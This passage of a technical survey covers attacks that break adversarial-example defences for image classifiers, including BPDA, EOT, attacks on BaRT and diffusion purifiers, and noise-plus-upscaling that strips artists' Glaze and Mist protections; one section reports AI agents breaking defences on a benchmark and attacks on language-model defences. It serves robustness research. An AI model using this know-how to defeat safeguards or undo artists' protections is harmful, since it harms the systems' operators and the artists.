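The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies the step to the image as it was before preprocessing. This gradient gives only roughly the right direction, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the real preprocessing with a differentiable approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times less effective, or stopped it from working at all.

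The identity function is a poor approximation of preprocessing that moves pixels far, because the gradient then ends up at the wrong positions. Cropping and resizing move pixels, but they are differentiable, so the attacker can use their true gradient.

### Averaging over random draws

For random preprocessing, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which raises the average loss over all the changes t that the system might apply. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

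$$\nabla_X\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[J(t(X), y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\nabla_X J(t(X), y)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_X J(t_i(X), y)$$

At each step, the attacker draws k random transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages the gradients. Drawing new transformations at every step keeps the perturbation from fitting one set. If parts of the preprocessing have no gradient, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate the missing derivatives.

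The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradient varies between outcomes, not on how many outcomes are possible. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed over all outcomes, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 30 draws gives the right sign 86% of the time, and averaging 100 gives it 98% of the time. The 12,528 possible outcomes of random resizing are therefore much less of an obstacle than they seem.

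EOT came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target labels, allowing for random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. They tested each image under 1,000 new random changes. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the true label 0.9% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made the classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints. Printing and photography had undone many IGSM perturbations in the 2016 experiment, but those perturbations were designed without allowing for the camera. Allowing for a wider range of changes generally requires a larger perturbation.

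### The 2018 re-evaluations

In 2018, researchers applied these techniques to four ImageNet defences that earlier sections described. The targeted attacks aimed at random labels.

| Defence | Attack | Budget | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | L∞ of 0.031 | 0% | 100% |
| Strongest transformation of Guo and colleagues | EOT, BPDA or both | Normalised L2 of 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
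| Pixel deflection | BPDA | L∞ of 4/255 | 0% | 97% |
| Trained denoiser of Liao and colleagues | Unmodified PGD | L∞ of 4/255 | 0% | 100% |

For random resizing, the worst result Xie and colleagues had reported was 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% using expectation over transformation (EOT) with a budget of 0.031, or about 8 grey levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs. They explain that Xie and colleagues' attack had overfitted to its fixed set of 21 outcomes. Xie and colleagues had assumed that a stronger attack must cover every outcome, but EOT only samples them.

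Against the defences of Guo and colleagues, EOT alone was enough for cropping, and BPDA with the identity was enough for JPEG compression and for reducing colour depth. Total variation minimisation and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT and BPDA. The strongest defence had kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.01 (about 1.3 grey levels on a mid-grey image), the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had tested. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

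Athalye and Carlini attacked pixel deflection by applying BPDA to its pixel swaps. They don't state how many images they used, but they published their code.

The denoiser does not obscure gradients, so ordinary PGD was enough to defeat it. Its success in the 2017 contest had depended on attackers not including it when they computed their attacks.

These defences were typical of their time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

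### Secret randomness, secret patches and the cost of attack

The attackers in the 2018 tests couldn't see the random choices a system makes at test time, which Guo and colleagues had stressed are hidden from an attacker. To use EOT, an attacker needs to know only which changes are possible and how likely each one is. Keeping the random choices secret prevents an attack tailored to a single outcome, but it doesn't stop a perturbation that works for nearly all outcomes.

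A better objection is that the defender could keep the quilting patches secret. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues added that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process, but they did not test this. But when Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained weights and kept the preprocessing entirely secret, quilting preserved only about half of the clean accuracy under IGSM.

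The patches came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who suspects quilting could build several substitute databases and average the gradient over them, treating the database as one more random choice. This might not reduce accuracy to 0%, but it should work better than ignoring the quilting. Keeping the patches secret may therefore make attacks harder, but its value is unproven.

A third objection is that an attack may be possible but require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues reject security claims based on limits on computation. They argue that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing for a factor of ten but less so for very large factors, since much of cryptography relies on attacks being possible in principle but requiring far too much computation in practice. For preprocessing, the strength of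 the objection depends on how fast the required computation grows as the defender adds randomness.

### Larger random mixtures

The most ambitious attempt to make such attacks harder is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak defences into one. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team applied up to ten of 25 image changes to each image. The changes, their order and their settings were all chosen at random. Ten changes can be put in more than 3.6 million different orders, before counting the settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among the changes used.

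The team could defeat each change separately with 100% reliability, so any robustness had to come from the mixture. Their attack combined EOT with BPDA, with up to 40 EOT iterations and a small neural network trained to imitate each change. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
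| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, five changes | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, ten changes | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

BaRT lowered clean top-1 accuracy by 11 points, but its top-1 accuracy under attack was 24 times that of the adversarially trained network. The ratio is so large mostly because the adversarially trained network was only 1.5% accurate under attack. When BaRT applied ten changes, targeted attacks never succeeded.

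NVIDIA also bases its argument on the computing time attacks require, with an explicit comparison to cryptography. Running all the attacks in its evaluation took almost a year of computing time on the company's DGX servers, but a single adversarial image requires far less. NVIDIA says that applying several changes takes a few hundred milliseconds per image. At 0.3 seconds each, an attack with 40 steps and 40 draws per step would take about eight minutes, even without parallel processing. Someone who wants a single image to fool a system could easily spend that long.

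Raff and colleagues thought BaRT worked because no single perturbation can survive so many combinations of changes. With ten changes, the gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.016, compared with 0.283 without preprocessing. However, these angles could also occur if a good perturbation existed but the gradient estimates were too noisy to find it. Two random directions in an image of this size have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.002, so the estimates did have some direction in common.

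### Re-evaluating the mixtures

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed that the attack on BaRT had been weak. BaRT's original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the defence with help from its developers. To save computation, they used Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD with EOT at ε = 16/255, for different ways of passing the gradient back through the image transformations.

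| Gradient used | Nearly full mixture (26 changes) | Differentiable changes only (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly trained stand-ins, as in the original tests | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| True gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained stand-in networks did worse than assuming that the changes do nothing. One reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves the picture further. They had also been trained on unaltered photographs but during the attack received images that earlier changes had already altered, and a bad approximation at any step can spoil the whole gradient.

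Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They started from 33 kinds of change, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. Accuracy was 89.0% on clean images. The usual EOT attack lowered it only to 70.8%, but an improved attack lowered it to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

The improved attack treats random preprocessing as a very large group of networks, one for each draw. A perturbation computed on some of them has to transfer to the rest, as in attacks on unknown networks. The attack first averages the network's raw scores over n draws and then computes a linear loss:

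$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x)), \qquad L = \max_{j\neq y} F_j - F_y$$

Standard EOT instead computes the ordinary loss for each draw and averages the gradients. When the classifier is confidently right on a draw, that loss has almost no gradient, so the draws where the attack most needs progress contribute least to the average. The linear loss, which uses raw scores, avoids this problem. Sitawarin and colleagues found that it reduced the variation between gradient estimates, and that attacks with less variation generally worked better.

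The other two improvements gave more weight to gradients that bypass the ResNet's blocks through its shortcut connections, and combined several momentum terms with different decay rates. All three improvements mattered, since accuracy fell to 23% with the momentum change alone and to 51% with the other two but no momentum. The attack needed more than 1,000 iterations before its success levelled off. Randomness therefore meant the attack needed more computation, but it came nowhere near preventing it.

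The 6.3% figure is for the tuned, fully differentiable defence on Imagenette's ten categories, not the original BaRT on ImageNet. The lowest accuracy for the mixture closest to the original was 25.2%, but that attack lacked the later improvements. On CIFAR-10, the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy. However, in the same Imagenette test, an adversarially trained network without random preprocessing kept 37.1%, so the tuned defence did worse than an older method.

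*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared a few months later, still counts BaRT among the few defences that resist attacks tailored to them. That is hard to accept, because accuracy fell from 52.3% to 25.2% just from the attacker using gradients that had been available all along. BaRT's 36% on ImageNet is better understood as measuring how well one particular attack worked.

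### Testing against an attacker who adapts

The BaRT team, like many others, had tried to do what the 2018 re-evaluations recommended. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers of new defences tested them with attacks designed for them in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed, in most cases to no better than that of an undefended network.

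These attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to optimise a loss that didn't measure success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to fool the classifier. The recommendation is to include preprocessing in the attack whenever possible. If the gradient is still unusable, an attack that relies only on the model's outputs may work better.

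One of the thirteen defences was the noise test of Roth and colleagues, which detects adversarial images by how their scores change when noise is added. Hosseini and colleagues had already evaded it in 2019. Against defences that detect adversarial images, Tramèr and colleagues often found it effective to pick an ordinary photograph from another category and make the attacked image match it at a layer inside the network. The attacked image then resembles normal input at that layer, so there is little for a detector to pick up.

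Standard attack suites can't replace this work. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack with ten EOT draws against their tuned defence, accuracy was 85.5%, while their own attack brought it down to 6.3%. AutoAttack usually stops at the first misclassification, which saves time on a deterministic network, but on a randomized one the next draw may well restore the correct label.

Reporting average accuracy separately for each attack can also make a defence look too strong. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack in the set fails on it.

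### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes the treatment of gradient masking as still evolving, because no single test procedure covers both deterministic and random systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. It concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, proofs of robustness and the ability to scale to large models.

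Trained neural compressors gave one of the more favourable recent results. Räber and colleagues, who had found that JPEG failed on ImageNet once the attacker allowed for it, tested these compressors against a range of informed attacks in 2025. One, called Hyperprior, showed the usual pattern of masked gradients and was vulnerable to adapted attacks. Two others, designed to produce realistic-looking pictures, lost only a little accuracy under such attacks.

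For one of these realistic compressors, attacks using the true gradient were the best or nearly the best, which is evidence against gradient masking. At ε = 16/255, however, attacks using a smooth stand-in sometimes did better, so part of the robustness at that budget may come from masking. The result deserves more weight than a test in which the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing, but BaRT also looked robust until it was tested with a better attack.

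*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also shows why the choice of adapted attack matters. It proposes a defence meant to mislead attackers who can only query a model and read its scores, by adding a deterministic bias to what they can measure. The defence kept its performance under EOT, but this test reveals little because, as the paper points out, averaging removes random variation but not a fixed bias. The second test is more relevant because it used an attack designed to estimate the defence's pattern and exploit it.

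Defences for language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve of them, most with success rates above 90%, and argues that testing practice for these defences is worse now than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

### AI systems that try to break defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Two of them later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can do this work. An AI agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that fool the defence. A program can check the result by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

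To find defences, they searched almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to a large preprint archive over ten years. They narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code, but could get only 46 to run after a few hours' effort on each. The rest usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. They stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong, but it does mean that most published defences need considerable work before anyone can test them with an attack.

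The benchmark has 51 implementations from the 46 papers. It also has 24 defences from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse. The table shows the share that AI agents broke, including figures from two later summaries of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Agent | Course versions | Researchers' own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on real code in the first version | 54% | 21% |
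| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The last row comes from the *AutoAdvExBench* conference abstract. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course versions but more than twice as well on real code. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working with messy research code rather than knowing how to attack a defence.

The scores have two main weaknesses as a measure of research ability. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the models may have seen those attacks in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. The benchmark also sometimes uses simplified versions of defences or poor settings, so a successful attack on one of these doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

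These figures date from 2025 and probably understate what current systems can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing ones, and the paper proposes such automated attacks as a minimum test for new defences. That result doesn't cover images, but together with the benchmark it suggests that adaptive attacks can now be automated.

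### When the attacker really is unaware

The unaware attacker is realistic when someone has to finish a perturbation before another person chooses the preprocessing, as artists do when they perturb their pictures to protect them from AI imitation. The operator of an image classifier usually installs the preprocessing first, so an attacker can study it, copy it or try different images.

Tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add small perturbations to artwork before the artist publishes it. The perturbations are meant to disrupt image generators that someone later fine-tunes on the pictures to copy the artist's style. Here the artist is in the attacker's position, and the forger can preprocess the pictures before training. The artist can't change the perturbations in pictures the forger has already downloaded.

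In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested these three tools on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images from ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. A 50% success rate for the forger means that people had no preference, and a rate near 0% means that the protection worked.

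The most effective preprocessing added random noise to the pictures and then enlarged them with a standard AI upscaler. Its median success rate was above 40% for each tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), although the generator's original training data probably included few of the contemporary artists' works. Adding noise alone, or cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model, also weakened the protection considerably.

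Glaze's developers claimed that it protected images even after JPEG compression followed by upscaling. Hönig and colleagues got past this protection by replacing the JPEG step with noise. The upscaler had been trained on noisy images and could remove the noise, whereas it exaggerated the marks left by JPEG. Even without preprocessing, using a different training script gave the forger a 30% success rate against Glaze.

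The median was just above 40%, so people still preferred the images made from unprotected art somewhat more often, and the tools retained a little of their effect. The study was small, and paid online workers judged the images because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. It used image generators and other perturbations instead of ImageNet classifiers and IGSM, so its percentages don't apply to the earlier tests, but whoever chooses the preprocessing last has the same advantage.

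Updates can't fully remove that advantage. Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist appeared after the user study, and Hönig and colleagues found that neither stopped their methods. Glaze's developers then released version 2.1 to counter those methods. Artists can use it for new work, but internet archives may still hold copies of their older pictures with the weaker perturbation, and a forger can train on those.

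## Cleaning images with diffusion and other generative models

JPEG compression, blur and pixel swaps make little use of what photographs usually look like. A generative model learns this from a large collection of pictures. If adversarial images are unlikely under the distribution of natural images, such a model can replace an attacked image with a similar but more likely one before classification. Researchers call this purification. Unlike the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, a purifier usually needs no adversarial images for training.

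### PixelDefend and the low-probability hypothesis

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the idea with PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to an image by predicting its pixel values one at a time:

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A generative model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images gave systematically lower probabilities to images attacked with a budget of 8 grey levels than to clean test images, whichever attack produced them. Random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, yet a ResNet still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly. A low probability may therefore show that an image has been altered, but it doesn't explain why a classifier mislabels it.

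PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within 16 grey levels of the input, so a value of 130 can become anything from 114 to 146. An exact search would take too long, so the method goes through the image row by row and replaces each value with the allowed value to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, given the values already set. Under IGSM with a budget of 8, PixelDefend raised the ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%.

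Song and colleagues also ran IGSM against the purifier and classifier together. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images and left them unchanged, because the gradient vanished as it passed back through the long chain of predictions. They took this as evidence that adversarial images for the whole system are hard to find. Athalye and colleagues avoided the long chain by using BPDA, replacing the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, and lowered accuracy to 9% at the same budget. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

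A related defence, Defense-GAN, replaces the input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and found images close to the originals that the generator could produce exactly and the classifier still got wrong. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, but the defence's actual search is imperfect and altered many of them, so a BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The result counts against the low-probability hypothesis, because it shows that an image can be plausible under the generative model and still fool the classifier.

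### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. To generate a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure, which uses only the last part of this process:

1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (essentially pure noise).
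2. Add the amount of noise that belongs to t*.
3. Go back to time 0 in small steps. At each step, the network estimates how to make the noisy image more probable, and the method moves the image slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For an attacked image x_a, the noised image is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

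where ϵ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β sets how quickly noise builds up. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the picture fades and the noise takes over.

For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15. With the usual noise schedule (β rising from 0.1 to 20) and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, this moves every value 11% of the way to mid-grey and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 59 grey levels. A perturbation of 4 grey levels shrinks to about 3.5, so the noise's standard deviation is about 17 times as large as the perturbation at each pixel.

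The noise doesn't erase the perturbation, because random noise mostly cancels out when summed along the perturbation's direction, as in the earlier linear example. In a 256 by 256 colour image, the perturbation is still about 27 times as large as the standard deviation of the noise along that direction. The denoising network therefore has to remove much of the perturbation by redrawing the fine detail.

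Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, or at least never moves them further apart. The same proof applies to any two sets of images, including photographs of cats and dogs. More noise hides both the perturbation and the object, and the method relies on the perturbation disappearing first.

They also bounded the L2 distance between the clean image x and the purified image x̂. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

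$$\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s, \qquad \gamma(t^*) = \tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

Here ϵ_a is the perturbation, C_δ depends on the image size and on δ, and C_s comes from an assumed limit on the network's output. The last two terms represent lost content and grow with t*, while the first doesn't shrink, so the bound is smallest at t* = 0, when the defence does nothing. The bound explains why too much noise is harmful, but not why a moderate amount should help.

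Experiments on CIFAR-10 provide evidence for a useful middle range of t*. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* grew, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

### The first ImageNet results

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, averaging gradients over 20 random draws (EOT). The attack took so much compute that they tested only 512 images.

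| Classifier behind DiffPure | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | 73.6% | 43.2% |

The accuracies under attack were 3 to 8 points higher than those of the best adversarially trained networks in the same comparison. When the attacker didn't know about DiffPure, the ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 67.0%, almost as high as on clean images. Without the defence, its accuracy on the same attacked images was 0%. An attacker who knew about DiffPure lowered accuracy by about 26 points more than one who didn't, so testing only with an unaware attacker would have overstated the defence's effectiveness.

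Backpropagation normally stores the results of every step, which takes too much memory for a purifier with 150 steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation along the same path, so memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

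### Attacks with better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shortened version of the purifier. This version removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits into memory. The attacker computes gradients through this surrogate but must fool the full purifier. The attack in *ADBM* (2024) instead computes full gradients using checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed. It also uses many random draws and attack steps.

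The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first two rows are from the original tests, the last is from *ADBM*, and the rest are from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity function | BPDA with EOT | 81.4% |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack with EOT | 70.6% |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4% |
| Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
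| Shortened purifier | PGD with EOT | 46.8% |
| Full gradient | PGD with EOT | 45.8% |

Changing only the gradient lowered accuracy under PGD by more than 27 points. With the shortened purifier, plain PGD was also much stronger than AutoAttack. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for this type of defence.

BPDA with the identity function broke PixelDefend but was the weakest attack on DiffPure. One explanation, from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that the identity approximates JPEG and blur reasonably well but not a diffusion purifier, which substantially changes even clean images. High accuracy under BPDA is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion defence is robust.

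The defence GDMP steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input, so that the content is preserved. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.6% under BPDA but only 24.1% under the attack of Lee and Kim, so testing with BPDA greatly overstated its robustness. Under Lee and Kim's attack, accuracy was 38.4% without the steering and 6.9% when the steering used another measure of similarity, SSIM. Steering the result towards an attacked image probably preserves some of the perturbation along with the content.

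Lee and Kim also contradict Nie and colleagues' finding that DiffPure made an adversarially trained network more robust. Under the stronger attack, purification lowered one such network's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, or to 53.0% with more noise.

### The ImageNet re-evaluations

Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier of their own. It adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combines the predictions from ten separate runs. They tested it on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50:

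| Defence | Clean images | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Eight rounds, ten runs combined | 70.7% | 42.2% |
| Best adversarially trained network in the test | 63.9% | 39.1% |

The 42.2%, from 2023, is the best-documented ImageNet accuracy under this stronger kind of attack, though newer methods may have exceeded it. Its lead over the other two is small. If the ImageNet test used 512 images, as the CIFAR-10 tests did, each purification figure has a sampling error of about 4 points either way.

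DiffPure scored only 2 points lower than in its original test on ImageNet, but 24 points lower on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from the attack, which ran for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and only 20 on ImageNet.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reports a larger drop on ImageNet. The attack stores the intermediate images and backpropagates through one segment of the purifier at a time. It also adds a second loss, which measures the distance between images from the noising and denoising phases at the same noise level. Raising this loss makes the purifier reconstruct the picture badly and gives the attacker a signal at many steps instead of only at the end.

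Kang and colleagues say their attack lowered accuracy on ImageNet by over 10% more than earlier attacks at 4/255. If this means over 10 percentage points below the original 40.9%, DiffPure's accuracy falls to about 30% or less. The 42.2% for the eight-round defence doesn't include a test against this attack, which came out later.

### One run, a vote or the worst case

Because purification is random, reported accuracy depends on how researchers count the runs. The table gives the chance that each of two hypothetical images counts as correct, where one is classified correctly on 80% of runs and the other on 40%.

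| Rule | 80% image | 40% image |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 40% |
| Majority of 11 runs | 99% | 25% |
| Right in all 11 runs | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Right in at least one of 11 runs | Almost 100% | 99.6% |

A majority vote helps with images that the system usually gets right and hurts with the others. In a CIFAR-10 test by Lee and Kim, combining 40 runs raised accuracy on clean images by 8 points but left accuracy under attack about the same. Athalye and colleagues used the last rule, requiring ten wrong answers out of ten. This is very hard for an attacker to achieve, so low accuracy under this rule is strong evidence against a defence. The third rule is more realistic for an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer.

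According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the proper way to handle randomness in these tests is still debated. The choice of attack can also change which defence ranks higher. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that adversarial training looks better under PGD with EOT, while purification looks better under AutoAttack. It notes that researchers typically judge a defence by its worst result.

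### Methods and tests since 2025

Much of the recent work changes how the purifier adds noise. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the amount of noise for each image, and *Divide and Conquer* (2025) combines different noise levels. Both follow Lee and Kim's procedure, taking gradients from a shortened purifier and running only 20 attack steps on ImageNet. *NADD* (2026) also averages over 20 draws and uses 512 images. It criticises GDMP's tests for hiding the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, which is unrealistic if the attacker knows the whole system.

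*MANI-Pure* (2025) uses a larger sample of 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, with PGD, BPDA with EOT and the standard version of AutoAttack, which is mainly for deterministic defences. Nie and colleagues ran both the standard version and the one for randomised defences and reported the lower accuracy, which is less likely to overstate robustness.

Some papers still test only against attackers who don't know about the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) runs AutoAttack against a bare ResNet-50 and then purifies the images, without computing any gradient through the purifier. That suits the paper's main subject, removing the protective perturbations that artists add to their pictures. As a test of a classifier's security, it repeats the easy case in which DiffPure had already kept 67% accuracy in 2022.

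DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a different kind of attack. It makes low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, not by the largest change to a pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0%. The paper's own defence kept substantially higher accuracy, including against images made for DiffPure, but it is new and has not yet had the independent re-evaluation that DiffPure has had.

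The 0.0% and the 45.8% at 8/255 are compatible because the attacker worked under a different limit in each case. The 0.0% means that DiffPure's robustness to small per-pixel changes doesn't carry over to other changes that people would barely notice.

### The cost of purifying an image

Nie and colleagues needed 17.14 seconds to purify and classify one ImageNet picture on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.062 seconds for the classifier alone. The method's running time is roughly proportional to t*, and they considered it too slow for real-time use.

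The eight-round defence of Lee and Kim takes 620 denoising steps per run and ten runs per image. That is 6,200 steps per image, about 41 times as many as DiffPure's 150. At DiffPure's speed per step, it would take about 12 minutes per image on the same processor. Newer hardware would make both methods faster, but the ratio would stay the same.

Purifiers may lose little accuracy when they use fewer denoising steps. In *ADBM*'s CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy under attack was 41.4% with one step of DDIM, a less random sampler, and 45.8% with 100 steps of the original sampler. Accuracy on clean images was slightly higher with the single step (91.8% against 90.5%). Some defences with mathematical guarantees also use fast denoisers of this kind.

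### Real robustness or unfinished attacks

Researchers disagree about where the remaining robustness comes from. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes it mainly to randomness. In its tests, purification was poor at removing the perturbation when the attacker knew the random draws in advance. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers behave and found that they rarely restored the original image, and more often smoothed the perturbation or redirected its effect.

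An experiment by Nie and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one that produces the same distribution of images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images barely changed, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Randomness can still provide real robustness. An attacker doesn't know the random draws and needs one perturbation that works for most of them, and for some images there may be none within the budget. It is hard to distinguish this from an attack that failed because it stopped too early or its gradients were too noisy. Random mixtures such as BaRT looked robust because the attack's gradients were too noisy.

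Nie and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain DiffPure's robustness, because its ImageNet accuracy was 62.9% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 40.9% under the full attack. This rules out one common sign of masking, a gradient-free attack that outperforms a gradient-based one. It is only modest evidence, though, because Square Attack compares scores between queries, and random changes in those scores can interfere with it too.

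On CIFAR-10, there is fairly good evidence of some real robustness at 8/255. The attacks using the shortened purifier and the full gradient left almost the same accuracy, 46.8% and 45.8%, even though the second was designed to be more thorough. Earlier improvements to the gradients had caused large drops, so this small one suggests that this type of attack is near its limit.

There is no comparable evidence for ImageNet. An attack with 20 steps and 20 draws per step needs 400 purifications per image, which would take about two hours on a V100 at DiffPure's full length, not counting the backward passes. With 1,000 steps, it would take about four days per image, or more than five years for 512 images on one V100. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand steps. Twenty steps is far fewer, so the 42.2% is best treated as an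 upper limit on the defence's robustness at 4/255.

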